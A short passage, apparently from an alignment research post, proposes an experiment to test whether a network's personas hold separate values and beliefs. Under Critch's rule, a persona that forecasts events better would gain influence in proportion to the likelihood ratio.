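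To find out whether a network holds separate bundles of values and beliefs, researchers would have to measure what each persona predicts about the same events, then show the model what happened. If the bundles are separate and Critch's rule applies, the persona that predicted better should gain influence by an amount that matches the likelihood ratio, even over choices unrelated to those events. If the personas share a world model, their forecasts should change together and their influence over unrelated choices should stay the same.
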